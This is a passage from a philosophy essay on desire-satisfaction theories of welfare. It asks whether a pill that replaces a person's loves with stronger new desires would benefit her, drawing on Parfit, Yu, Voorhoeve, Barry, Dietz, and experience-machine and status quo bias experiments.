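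The pill still gives the better result, though by a smaller proportion than before. If she gets it after 40 years, with 20 left, the result with the pill falls to 1,800 and she should be left alone. So this weighting protects older people with long attachments, but new desires with a strength of more than 300 would reverse even that result. If the weight stops growing after ten years, as Mariqueo-Russell's remarks allow, all the desires in the example get full weight, and the totals return to +120 and +80.

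Averaging the strength does not help the woman either, because her new passion is as steady as her old love. A weighting for stability would count against a pill that wore off after a week, and against a series of pills, such as one that gave her a new enthusiasm every month for whatever was easiest to supply. But a manipulator could still raise her score by replacing her attachments once and then leaving her alone.

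If duration were measured only up to the time of the choice, the new desires would have no weight, because they would not yet have lasted for any time. The theory would then not say that the replacement is better for the woman. But it would also exclude every other future desire, including those that she will have whatever anyone does, so it would no longer be a theory about stability.

### Preferences about a whole life

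Parfit's remedy for the addictive drug is a global theory, which counts only preferences about a life as a whole or some part of it taken as a whole. This works because the addict's regret lasts. The woman's preference about her whole life, however, changes when she takes the pill. Beforehand she prefers the life with her family, and afterwards she prefers her new life. A global theorist must therefore decide which preference to use, or how to combine them. Hemmerich observes that a global theory settles which desires count but not how to add them up, so all four rules remain available. If the theorist adds up her whole-life preferences by strength and duration, taking the pill can count as better for her simply because it makes her later preference strong enough.

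Heathwood also mentions people who live in the moment and never consider their lives as a whole, and beings that cannot. They have no preferences of this kind, but their lives can still go well or badly. He reports a doubt raised by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer about whether a global desire should always prevail when it conflicts with a local one. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* adds the problem of "automaximisation". On a global theory, a person has some choice about which desires count, which seems attractive when she wants to disown an addiction. But if her own view of her life determines how well it goes, she could maximise her welfare by adopting a more favourable view.

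In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows that the difficulty remains even if a theorist includes people's preferences about which preferences to have. Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would come to love banking. He wants to stay an artist and to keep caring about art. Voorhoeve scores how well each combination of career and values satisfies Paul, from 0 for the worst combination he can consider to 1 for the best. By Paul's present standards, struggling as an artist scores 0.8. Thriving as a banker with a banker's values scores 0.3 by those standards, but 1 by the standards he would have as a banker.

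If the theorist judges each life by the values that Paul would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This gives no independent weight to his wish to remain an artist at heart, although Voorhoeve thinks that an interest in shaping one's own values is central to a human life. The theorist could instead always use the values Paul has now. Then, if he drifted into banking, turning him back into an artist would count as benefiting him, even if he no longer saw anything in art. Voorhoeve also objects to an average weighted by how long Paul holds each set of values. If Paul had been an artist at heart for 30 years and a banker at heart for 10, evening classes that restored his taste for art would improve his welfare, even though he would see no value in them.

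Voorhoeve assumes that Paul's values change through his friends, his surroundings or the passage of time, and allows that coercion or the subversion of his mental capacities might discredit his later view. A global theorist can therefore ignore the woman's later approval of a forced pill because of how it came about, and go by her earlier preference. However, this explanation depends on the force, so it does not apply to someone who lost the same attachments as agreeable colleagues gradually drew her into a new life.

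### Yu's hidden desires

A summative theorist might accept the sums but argue that they leave something out. Yu takes this approach in *Hidden Desires* to the case in which a pill leaves a woman's score unchanged. The woman, whom Dorsey calls Faith, is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She only has to pass one last set of tests, which she would do. She could instead take a pill that makes her want, just as strongly, to be the pilot she already is. If each desire has a strength of 5, the theory seems to imply that she should have no preference between the tests and the pill. Most people think she should take the tests.

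Yu believes that readers reach this judgment because they assume, correctly, that Faith wants more than the story mentions. She probably wants to keep the desires that make her who she is, to avoid artificial changes to her mind, and to have a meaningful life in which she works towards a goal and achieves it. These desires can be dispositions that she has never put into words. A lifelong supporter of a baseball team may never have thought about wanting to remain one, yet the idea of losing interest would upset her. If Faith has just one such desire, with a strength of 3, becoming an astronaut gives her 5 + 3 = 8, and the pill gives her 5 − 3 = 2.

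An objector can suppose that the pill also creates a counter-desire, such as a wish of strength 3 to be rid of the ambition to go into space. That raises the score with the pill to 5 − 3 + 3 = 5. This is still less than the 8 for refusing, because the ambition is frustrated if Faith takes the pill and satisfied if she refuses it. Yu concedes that a counter-desire of strength 6 would make the scores equal and Faith's self-interest neutral, but considers this an acceptably small drawback. Faith might still have a reason of self-respect to honour her existing commitments.

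The proposal explains a good deal about Faith. It also explains why a child who wants chocolate ice cream and can have it would lose nothing by swapping that desire for an equally strong desire for vanilla, and having vanilla instead. According to Yu, this is because she has no wish to remain a lover of chocolate. Because Yu keeps the connection between prudence and the welfare score, some changes of desire can be prudent on this theory. For example, a man who badly wants to be taller would do well to become content with his height.

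It is less successful as a defence against replacement in general, though Yu did not set out to give one. Suppose the woman in the numerical example has a hidden desire of strength 30 to go on loving the people she loves. Her total without the pill rises from 80 to 110, and her total with it falls from 120 to 90, so she is now better off without it. But stronger new desires would make the pill better for her again. If they have a strength of 180 instead of 150, her total with the pill returns to 120, which is 10 more than without it. For a hidden desire of strength h, the strength of the new desires must exceed 110 + 2h. St. Jules makes essentially this reply both to hidden desires and to Parfit's global preferences, since the case assumes that the gains by the new attitudes exceed all the losses by the old ones, whatever those losses include. Yu's concession about Faith already allows this,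 since a counter-desire of strength 7 would make the pill better for her.

The hidden desires that Yu names may also be weaker obstacles than they look. St. Jules's pill might satisfy the wish for a meaningful life quite well, since Arneson sets himself goals after taking it and pursues them with great energy. The wish not to change by artificial means would not protect Paul from his banker friends.

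A theorist could give desires about one's own desires absolute priority, so that satisfying other desires could never outweigh them. But a pill can alter those desires too, and the theorist would then have to explain why the old ones take priority over the new. Heathwood's worry also applies, because people and animals without such desires would get no protection, however much they loved their companions. A dog has no desires about its own desires, but an owner who could make it forget one family and adore another might still wonder whether that would be good for the dog.

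### Objective lists

Objective-list theorists seem able to answer the objection more easily, because they do not have to accept that whatever a person comes to want is good for her. Arneson might say that Faith should become an astronaut because that is objectively the better life. Yu reports that Dorsey answers by supposing that the two careers are equally good in themselves. Even then, it seems wrong that she should be indifferent between pursuing her ambition and erasing it.

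A list that gives close relationships enough weight will count St. Jules's pill as a loss, but a manipulator can choose a different pill. Suppose it makes the woman leave her husband and friends and become equally devoted to other people, who are kinder and wittier and have more in common with her. Her new work is also more valuable by the list's standards, so everything she loses is replaced by something that ranks higher.

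The list contains friendship in general, not her particular friendship with the person who sat beside her at school. A theorist might answer that a shared past makes a friendship better, so a new one cannot match it at first. This is true of many friendships, and it would often make replacement worse for her. But the new friends may have 40 years to build a shared past, and if a shared past is one good quality among others, enough warmth or understanding can make up for its absence. If the theorist says instead that it is good for the woman to love these particular people, the theorist has to explain why it is good for her and not for a stranger who might love them equally well. The natural explanation is that the woman already loves them, which makes the theory depend on her attitudes again.

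Voorhoeve ends by recommending a list for a different purpose, which is to give a society a public standard for comparing the welfare of citizens who disagree about what makes a life good. The list would include health, leisure, family life, and the conditions that enable people to keep or develop the values they want to have. The last item would count against the pill, but like a hidden desire it has limited weight, and large enough gains elsewhere on the list would outweigh it. Giving it unlimited weight would protect the marriage from every pill, but it would also mean that someone who had to give up one cherished pastime to be cured of a painful illness was worse off for the cure.

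## Can our judgments about these cases be trusted?

Each of these theories either accepts some such pill or has another problem because it rejects them all. A defender of welfare maximisation may therefore prefer to question the judgment about the pill. People are often wrong about what is good for them. They refuse treatments that would help them, or stay in jobs that make them miserable because they think loyalty requires it. Perhaps the woman who refuses the pill is making this kind of mistake, and so are readers who agree with her.

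### Errors about one's own good

St. Jules grants in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* that people make such mistakes, and gives three sources. A person may not know the consequences of a choice, including how she would feel about them, as is often the case with children. She may discount attitudes she will have later, which is unfair to her future self. Or she may neglect some of her current attitudes, as people do when they reason carefully about a decision but ignore their own feelings. In each case she gives the wrong weight to her present or future attitudes, so someone who weighs them better may know better what is good for her.

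According to St. Jules, the woman makes none of these mistakes, because the wishes that favour the pill never exist if she refuses it. She also has no suppressed feeling now in favour of accepting it. An adviser who claimed to know better would have to appeal to attitudes that she neither has nor will have.

So the regret many people feel about smoking or failing to save is no evidence against her, though she may still be making a mistake. A summative theorist will say that the list of errors should also include passing up a large benefit, even if no one is left to regret it. St. Jules would answer that the pill offers no benefit, which is the point in dispute.

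The argument also has trouble with some ordinary cases. Suppose a man refuses to try sailing because he wrongly assumes he would hate it. He seems to be making the first kind of mistake, since he does not know how he would feel. Yet if he never sails, his love of sailing never exists, and by the reasoning about the pill he has neglected nothing. The natural reply is that he already wants to enjoy himself, and sailing would serve that wish. But the woman presumably wants to enjoy herself too, and the pill would serve that wish very well. She avoids error only if she has given this wish proper weight and still cares more about her family and her work.

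St. Jules describes the refuser in this way, so the argument succeeds for the imagined case. It gives less support to real people who refuse to change, because they can seldom tell how much of their reluctance comes from love of what they have and how much from a poor understanding of the alternative.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias might also explain the refusal. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define it as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one of their examples, researchers offered the same six combinations of reliability and price to two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60 per cent of the group with the more reliable supply preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had.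 In the second group, 58 per cent preferred to keep what they had, and fewer than 6 per cent wanted the first group's more reliable service.

Few people are attached to their electricity contract, so status quo bias is a plausible explanation for why they keep it. The effect is also fairly robust. Xiao, Lam, Piara and Feldman repeated four scenarios from the original 1988 research in two preregistered experiments, each with just over 300 American participants. They found strong support for the bias in three of the scenarios, which concerned budgets, investments and college jobs.

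Bostrom and Ord illustrate their test for status quo bias with human intelligence. Many people think that safely raising it would have bad consequences overall, and most of them would also object to lowering it. People who hold both views must explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. If they cannot, we have reason to suspect that they favour the present level because it is the present one.

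St. Jules applies the test to the pill by asking whether the changed Arneson would want to change back. He would not, which suggests that he prefers whatever life he is in. But this applies the test loosely, because Bostrom and Ord put both questions to a single judge, whereas Arneson has different values before and after the pill. He could want to stay as he is at both times because of a bias, or because he loves Sam at one time and science at the other.

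Applying the reversal test more strictly requires a quantity that can go up or down, and the obvious candidate is the woman's lifetime satisfaction. She refuses the pill that would give her more satisfying attachments, and she would also refuse one that gave her less satisfying ones. These refusals don't show that she considers her present level of satisfaction ideal, because she would be delighted if her work went better or her daughter recovered from an illness, and either would raise it. She objects only to raising it by losing what she loves. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for continuous quantities and say that it is less conclusive for very large changes.

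In a well-known experiment, students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the students may have become fond of what they had been given, and that this need not be irrational. They set such fondness aside because they are interested in judgments about what is best overall, which should not depend on the judge's own likings. But it is harder to set aside the woman's likings when asking what is good for her.

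The second pill, which restores Arneson's old attitudes, helps to distinguish attachment from a mere preference for the status quo. Just after he takes it, the status quo is living alone with his science books. If he merely preferred that, he would go on reading, but in St. Jules's story he goes back to Sam.

That clears Arneson of bias, but the reader's judgment could still be biased, because the story starts with his marriage and readers may favour whichever life they meet first. Reversing the story tests this. A solitary man who has loved only science since he was a boy is offered a pill that would make him abandon it for a spouse, friends and mountain biking, with a higher lifetime score. On St. Jules's view, he has as good a reason to refuse as Arneson had. A reader who thinks that this man would be better off with the pill, but that Arneson would not, probably values marriage and friendship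 for their own sake and has no objection to replacement as such. A reader who agrees with both refusals is at least consistent, but a strong status quo bias would produce the same answers.

### Experiments with Nozick's machine

Most of the experimental evidence concerns Nozick's experience machine. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's offer by asking American students, 24 for each version, to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation and to say whether they would leave it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent if they were really millionaires in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13 per cent as the share who chose reality in the reversed case, but that figure is for the prison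 version and represents three students. The difference between the prison and Monaco results shows that the students cared about how pleasant each life would be, which a preference for the life they already had does not explain.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, used larger groups. He gave each first-year philosophy or marketing student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own version, 66 preferred reality. In the version that Weijers considers least biased, students advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55 per cent recommended the machine.

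A good part of the shift from 16 per cent in favour of the machine to 55 was due to something other than status quo bias. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, slides for a later talk, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 percentage points to removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias.

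Rowland objects that Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable. Someone who values both pleasure and reality could recommend the machine because the extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and put the case to 81 people recruited online, and 73 of them chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the survey as seriously flawed because participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland had asked participants to explain their choices, though, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference.

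Hindriks and Douven (2018) swapped the experience machine for a pill that makes the user feel better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of their participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, and this one leaves the user in touch with the world. The replacement pill shares both features, so people who refuse it are unlikely to be reacting to the technology or to a loss of contact with reality. But the replacement pill changes what a person cares about, whereas Hindriks and Douven's pill changes how she feels about her life.

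Two of Weijers's later surveys come closest to testing the effect of attachments. The philosopher Basil Smith had pointed out that De Brigard's students would lose all their existing relationships by leaving the machine, so their reluctance might have had little to do with the status quo. Weijers described a machine in which the user meets only simulated people, including improved versions of her family and friends. He asked 140 Americans what would be best for them, ignoring the effects on others, and 42 per cent said that they should accept. Another 101 read that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68 per cent of this group said that they should accept.

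Weijers concludes that reality loses about half its value for people once their relationships are gone. A hedonist has a simpler explanation for the greater willingness to plug in, which is that life without one's family is lonely. In Weijers's exploratory analysis of both surveys, participants who described their relationships as supportive and rewarding were somewhat more willing to plug in, which is odd if others refused out of affection for particular people. He warns that he had not corrected for the large number of variables, so the pattern may be due to chance. Even in the first survey, more than two in five participants thought that exchanging real relatives for better copies was best for themselves, so philosophers should not assume that everyone shares their aversion to replacement.

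In all these experiments, people keep their desires. The machine affects whether those desires are really satisfied, and the pill affects their mood. No participant was asked to judge a life in which a person stops loving her family and comes to love something else, so these studies can't show whether the verdict on the replacement pill is a bias. De Brigard (2025) continues the older debate in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again using the inverted machine to argue that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to plug in. One could adapt Weijers's design to replacement by describing a stranger who has alternated between two sets of attachments, without remembering the changes, and must now settle on one.

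### Changes of character and feeling

Other research does concern changes to the person. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) found that people are more reluctant to alter traits that they see as fundamental to who they are. This fits the refusal of the pill, but it does not show whether the reluctance is reasonable. People do want to change in some ways, however. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports that they generally want more of all 24 character strengths on a standard list, such as bravery and gratitude, and especially of those they lack. A woman may well want to be braver without wanting to love a different family, and becoming braver might help her look after the one she has.

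Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found that people underestimate how much they will change, which is a better reason to distrust refusals in real life. Someone who turns down a new life to keep what she loves now may be protecting attachments that would have faded within ten years anyway. This doubt doesn't apply to the woman in the example because, by stipulation, her attachments would have lasted.

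*Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy* discusses the experiment that comes closest to testing an altered attachment. Participants read about a pill that reliably intensifies romantic love. After taking it for a month, a character suddenly feels madly in love with their partner again and decides to stay. The pill changes what someone cares about, but it revives an old attachment, so a person could welcome it for the same reason she would refuse replacement.

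### Are the cases too remote?

The same paper rejects the idea of a completely reliable love drug. It argues that real drugs might at most make it easier for a couple to do the hard work of therapy. Many readers will have the same doubt about the replacement pill.

Cruder changes of this kind do occur, however. Mantione and colleagues (2014) reported a patient whose musical taste changed during deep brain stimulation, which delivers electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. Gaining a new favourite singer is a much smaller change than gaining a new family, but the case shows that a physical intervention can alter what a person enjoys without first giving him a reason to enjoy it. The artificial minds that St. Jules considers, which include uploaded human minds, might be open to more thorough changes.

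A more serious worry is that people judge strange cases badly, whether or not the cases could happen. Weijers found that about a third of those who refused Nozick's experience machine had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophical training helps less than one might hope. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) found such failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across versions of the machine.

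Readers of the pill case must accept even more, including that the pill works perfectly, that the new passion never fades and that the abandoned family does not suffer. Anyone who still doubts one of these things may refuse the pill for the sake of the woman's happiness, which is no objection to maximising it. Dread can have a similar effect, since the thought of ceasing to love one's children is painful now, and people put off unpleasant things that would benefit them later, such as going to the dentist.

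Some answers that researchers count as failures are harder to dismiss in this context. One of Löhr's philosophers wrote that he could not ignore his husband and son. This seems irrelevant in a test of hedonism, because the question was only what would be good for him. But such a remark can express an attachment as well as a duty, and the pill case is meant to test whether his attachments help determine what is good for him.

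## Can newly created desires be left out of the count?

If the attachments a person already has help to determine what is good for him, a theorist still has to explain why attachments created by a pill would not. The simplest proposal is to leave the new ones out. In the numerical example, the woman's old desires contribute +80 over her life if nobody interferes and −30 if she gets the pill. The pill gives a higher total only because the desires it creates add 150. It is hard to find a reason to exclude that 150 that doesn't also exclude desires that plainly matter, such as those she will have in old age.

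### Barry's answer to Rawls

Rawls assumed that if satisfied desires are valuable, it must be valuable to have as many of them as possible. Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, agreed that anyone who believes this must be ready to exchange his loyalties for new ones. But he thought it more plausible to say that desire satisfaction is valuable because it is good for a person to get the things he actually wants. Someone who holds this view has no reason to look for new wants that are easier to satisfy.

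Barry modeled his answer on a line Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 in a debate about population: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Barry suggested that a desire theorist could likewise say, "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires."

Barry illustrated the point with a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil, played by George Burns. The Devil puts him into the body of a famous rock star, while somebody else moves into his old house with his wife. The songwriter complains that this is not what he bargained for, and Barry thinks he is right, because he wanted his own life, but with hit songs. The film shows how specific people's wants usually are. But the songwriter keeps his old desires, so he can still object to the change. If the Devil had also made him love the rock star's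 life, the example would not help unless Barry could show that the new love should not count.

Goodin (1991), in *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, replied that the mistake is to treat wants as if they had moral claims apart from the people who have them. He argued that preference utilitarians should care about how particular people's lives go, including whether they fulfil their projects. That seems right, but it does not resolve the case of the pill. After taking it, the woman is still a particular person, and she fulfils her projects. We would need to know why her old projects are more truly hers than the new ones.

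Goodin's remark also points to a weakness in Barry's analogy. When a couple decides not to have a child, no one exists to miss out on a happy life, which is one reason to be neutral about making happy people. But a person who never acquires a desire still exists and may be missing something, so one can accept Narveson's slogan and still doubt Barry's.

### Wanting things and wanting satisfaction

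Barry's answer needs an account of what is good about getting what one wants. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about this in *Value Based on Preferences*. Österberg holds that the value lies in the fact that a preference is satisfied, whereas Rabinowicz holds that it lies in whatever the person prefers. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, applies the same distinction to welfare and calls Rabinowicz's position the object view and Österberg's the combo view.

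Suppose Ronnie wants to dance at a party. On the object view, dancing is good for him because he wants to dance, but his desire is not part of the good. On the combo view, the good is the combination of his wanting to dance and his dancing. We can produce such combinations by creating new desires as well as by satisfying existing ones, so the combo view suggests that a person should have as many of them as possible. On the object view, only dancing and the other things Ronnie wants are good for him, which does not imply that he should acquire more desires.

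Van Weelden argues that the combo view is not a subjective theory. Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. She may be indifferent to the compound fact that she wants to meet him and does, yet the combo view implies that this compound is good for her whatever she thinks of it. The view then becomes an objective list theory with desire satisfaction as the only item on the list. Requiring her to have a further desire that her desires be satisfied does not help, because explaining the value of satisfying that desire would require a still higher-order desire, and so on without end.

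A similar idea appears in a 2008 blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, *Inducing Desire Satisfactions*. Everyone wants to get what they want, but the phrase is ambiguous. A boy who wants what his sister is having may want that particular slice of cake, or he may want whatever she has. Similarly, a person who wants to get what she wants usually has certain things in mind, such as finishing her book or seeing her children grow up, rather than the satisfaction of any desires whatsoever. Chappell thinks that people who overlook the ambiguity conclude too quickly that particular goals are only a means to satisfaction in general. If they were, it would be a favour to give somebody a strong desire to count blades of grass, along with access to a lawn.

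A reader objected that Chappell would be content if his goals were different. Chappell agreed, but denied that this gives him any reason to find the prospect attractive now. He added that a desire theorist who insists the change would be better for him is overriding Chappell's own judgment of what is good for him, which is what desire theorists accuse objectivists of doing.

Another reader pointed out that we do sometimes want our desires satisfied, whatever they turn out to be. Parents want this for their children, and a person thinking about retirement may hope to get what she wants then without knowing what it will be. Chappell accepted this within limits. He suggested that we trust future desires to grow coherently out of present ones, and that no parent would let a mad scientist turn a child into a supremely satisfied counter of grass blades. This explains the parents' attitude well.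 But once we admit that people care in advance about desires they do not yet have, Chappell's distinction excludes at most those new desires that have too little connection with what the person already cares about.

The object view has the same limitation. After the pill, the woman wants to learn about the world, so on this view learning about it is good for her. The view is an account of what her good consists in, and it leaves open whether desires created by the pill can help to determine it. Van Weelden accepts that both views may assign everybody the same level of welfare, and that one must decide separately which desires count. He gives the example of Elon, who wants humans to colonise Mars but loses the desire before they do. Whether the colony is good for him depends on whether a desire must still exist when its object comes about, and a supporter of either view can answer yes or no.

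Van Roojen (1996) makes a related point in a comment on Rabinowicz and Österberg. Rabinowicz defends an actualist version of the object view, which uses people's actual desires to assess even imagined worlds where they have different ones. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) object that this is no longer a theory about anyone's welfare. If we now prefer that rainforests survive even in a world where nobody cares about them, Rabinowicz must say that their survival would be valuable in that world, though it satisfied no one there. According to van Roojen, an observer who cared about people's welfare would do better to want for them whatever they would want in the situation being assessed. Such an observer would want the woman who has taken the pill to have her science books. The version of the object view that best fits welfare therefore counts the 150 after all.

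### The case for each side

Dietz calls the view in Barry's slogan reactive and its rival proactive. On the proactive view, a person benefits directly from acquiring a desire and having it satisfied. On the reactive view, one can benefit people only by satisfying desires they already have, in some sense of "already have" that needs spelling out.

Rosati's hypnotised woman and Kate's wish for a red tree support the reactive view, which also fits David Hume's idea that reason serves our desires and cannot tell us which ones to have. If we find ourselves wanting certain things, practical thinking is about how to get them. A theorist who tells us to obtain satisfied desires, whatever they are for, sets us a goal we may not share, as a hedonist does by telling us to obtain pleasure. Dietz concludes that the reactive view has the better claim to be subjective.

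The object view weakens this last argument. Someone could hold that the things a person wants are good for her because she wants them, and count every desire she has at any time in her life, including implanted ones. They would not treat satisfaction as good in itself, but they would still have to say that the woman gets more of what is good for her with the pill. A theory can therefore be subjective about why things are good for people without being reactive.

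On the other side, Dietz says that a person who hardly cares about anything seems to lack something important. It also seems bad to acquire a desire that will be frustrated, which suggests that it is good to acquire one that will be satisfied. The proactive view also better explains why death can be a great misfortune. A newborn baby, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover may have no significant desires about the distant future. If they die, they miss many satisfactions, most of which would have come from desires they had not yet formed. It is hard to explain on the reactive view why that loss matters to them.

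### Two tests

A reactive theory must also say how to treat a desire once somebody has created it. Dietz imagines a hypnotist who makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic. We may doubt that the hypnosis did her any good, but now that she wants the book, getting it seems to benefit her. She has a self-interested reason to buy it, and a kind friend has a reason to buy it for her.

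Suppose instead that the hypnotist has not yet acted. A bystander knows that the hypnosis will happen and cannot stop it, but he can order the book today so that it arrives when she wants it. He seems to benefit her too, even though the desire does not exist when he places the order. Dietz thinks that a reactive theorist should accept both judgments, because the friend and the bystander are each responding to a desire that, from their point of view, is simply a fact.

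The two tests are hard to reject, since they rely on little more than the weak principle that it is better to have a given desire satisfied than frustrated. They nevertheless cause trouble for Barry's slogan if one takes neutrality literally. Compare three ways the woman's life could go, which are otherwise alike:

- A: nobody hypnotises her, and she does not own the book.
- B: she acquires the desire and gets the book.
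- C: she acquires the desire and does not get the book.

Both tests require B to be better for her than C. But if creating a desire made no difference to her welfare, B and C would each be exactly as good for her as A, and therefore as good as each other.

One response is that creating a frustrated desire is bad but creating a satisfied one is not good, so A and B are equal and C is worse. Another is to let the ranking depend on who is judging, or when. A third is that lives with different desires can't be ranked at all, so "neutral" does not mean "equally good". But then the woman's lives with and without the pill may also be incomparable, which is a weaker conclusion than St. Jules wants.

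### Satisfied desires as nothing gained

Fehige takes the first way out, since under antifrustrationism satisfied desires add nothing. His view passes both tests, because the book saves the woman from frustration. Peter Singer has compared the idea to entering a debit and later cancelling it.

Antifrustrationists reject the pill, by −10 to −65, only if the desires it erases still count as frustrated. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains how a manipulator could try to avoid this frustration. If a person does not want anyone to interfere with her desires, the manipulator changes this higher-order desire first and the others afterwards. On Zinke's account, nobody has then violated the higher-order desire, because it no longer exists. An antifrustrationist who agrees must score the pill at 0 and prefer it to leaving her alone.

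The problem with this view is its pessimism. Never existing scores 0, so the woman's happy life at −10 is worse for her than no life. Even a life in which every desire is satisfied is only as good as never existing. Fehige accepts these implications, and so does David Benatar, a philosopher known for arguing that it is better never to be born. But as Dietz points out, the ideas that made the reactive view attractive were not pessimistic. Someone can think that a person's good must suit the person she already is without thinking that she would have lost nothing by never existing.

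Dietz adds that antifrustrationism is not truly reactive, because it implies that we should avoid the state of frustration whether or not we care about avoiding it. He compares the view to a hedonism that counts only pain. This objection is weaker, because an antifrustrationist could adopt a version of the object view and say that losing her family is itself bad for the woman, because she wants to keep them. The pessimism would remain, since keeping them would still add nothing above 0.

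### Desires with the wrong cause

A more familiar remedy is to exclude desires that came about in the wrong way. These might include desires produced by advertising or hypnosis, and adaptive preferences, which people form in response to having few options. Under such a rule, the pill's 150 no longer counts, so the woman is better off without the pill, at +80 rather than −30.

This proposal fails both tests. If implanted desires never count, the hypnotised woman does not benefit from getting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, however much she now wants one. Even if she went on wanting one for 30 years, her friends would have no reason, for her sake, to get it for her.

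The rule also protects her against only some ways of changing her desires. As Dietz notes, a person would still become better off by acquiring more satisfied desires of the approved kind. A theory with this rule would therefore count a gain of 40 if agreeable colleagues gradually brought about the same change. The rule could even exclude the attachments it was meant to protect, such as her love for her family, if they began with a strict upbringing that gave her no chance to want anything else.

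### Only the desires she has now

Presentists count only the desires that exist at the time of the choice. This way of thinking about welfare has a long tradition. Heathwood uses the name "Life Preferentism" for the idea that one life is better for a person than another if she now desires it more, or would in some idealised situation, and he finds versions of it in Henry Sidgwick, Rawls and Richard Brandt. Before the woman gets the pill, presentism gives +80 without it and −30 with it. Afterwards the new desires count, so presentism passes the test about the hypnotised woman who already wants her book.

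The answer therefore depends on when the question is asked. Suppose someone gives the woman the pill on Tuesday and all the new desires begin at once. On Monday, her life with the pill scores −30. On Wednesday, the same life scores +120, because the new desires are no longer in the future. It seems strange that anybody's lifetime welfare could rise by 150 only because two days have passed.

Presentism also fails the bystander test, because the bystander orders the book before the desire exists. For the same reason, it cannot explain why a young man who cares nothing about his old age would do well to save for it. Dietz also mentions Heathwood's argument that such theories make self-sacrifice hard to explain. If the best life for a person is whichever she now prefers, someone who gives up her career to nurse a sister, and prefers to do so knowing what she will lose, has chosen what is best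 for herself.

St. Jules thinks the young man is mistaken to neglect his future wishes, so the defence of the woman's refusal cannot rest on presentism.

### Desires after reflection

Perhaps the person would reject the new desires on reflection. Many desire theorists already count only the desires a person would want herself to have if she were fully informed and thought carefully, which excludes some foolish desires. But whether this restriction also excludes the desires the pill creates depends on which version of the person does the reflecting.

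If it is the woman as she is now, the answer will probably be favourable. She has no desire to spend her life reading about science, and better information would not necessarily give her one. But Dietz argues that this answer depends entirely on the reference to the present. The theory is a form of presentism with better-informed desires, and it has the same problems with savings and bystanders.

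If the theorist also consults the woman as she would be after taking the pill, the new desires count again, because her later self is just as well informed and still wants to go on reading. The calculation returns to +80 against +120, so the pill is better for her. One could still exclude her new passion on the ground that nobody who reflected properly would endorse a passion with such an origin, but that is an objection to its cause, and it denies her the benefit of satisfying it.

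### Only the desires she will have anyway

Necessitarians offer a more promising rule, which counts a desire only if it will exist whatever is chosen. The young man will want money in old age whether or not he saves, so that desire counts. The woman will have her new passion only if she gets the pill, so it does not count. Her old attachments exist before the choice, so they do count, and the result is again +80 against −30.

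This result depends on treating her love for her daughter as one lasting desire that already exists. Suppose we count her love next year as a separate desire from her love today. Next year's love will exist only if nobody gives her the pill, so a strict necessitarian would leave it out along with the new passion. That leaves only the 35 already satisfied, which is the same in both outcomes, so the pill makes no difference to her. A necessitarian who wants to protect attachments has to say that a person can already have a desire about future years, and that ending the desire before those years arrive counts against the choice.

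"Whatever is chosen" also needs explaining, because different people face different choices. The hypnotist can determine whether the woman will want *The Song of Roland*, but the bystander can't. Dietz makes this explicit in a proposal called choice-relative desire satisfactionism, on which satisfying a desire benefits a person, from the standpoint of a particular judge at a particular time, only if the desire's existence does not depend on what the judge does at that time. This gives the right result in both tests. The hypnotist must leave the desire out when deciding whether to hypnotise her, and the bystander should include it when deciding whether to order the book. Once the hypnosis is over, the hypnotist should include it too, and so has a reason to buy her a copy.

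Leaving out newly created desires means that a life no longer has a single level of welfare. Suppose a doctor is about to put the pill in the woman's coffee, and a nurse knows but cannot prevent it. For the doctor, the life with the pill scores −30 and the life without it +80. The new desires count for the nurse, who has no power over them, so for the nurse the scores are +120 and +80. They may agree about every fact and both be right, but the doctor must call the pill a serious harm and the nurse must call it a benefit. After the woman has drunk the coffee, the doctor can correctly judge that it did her good.

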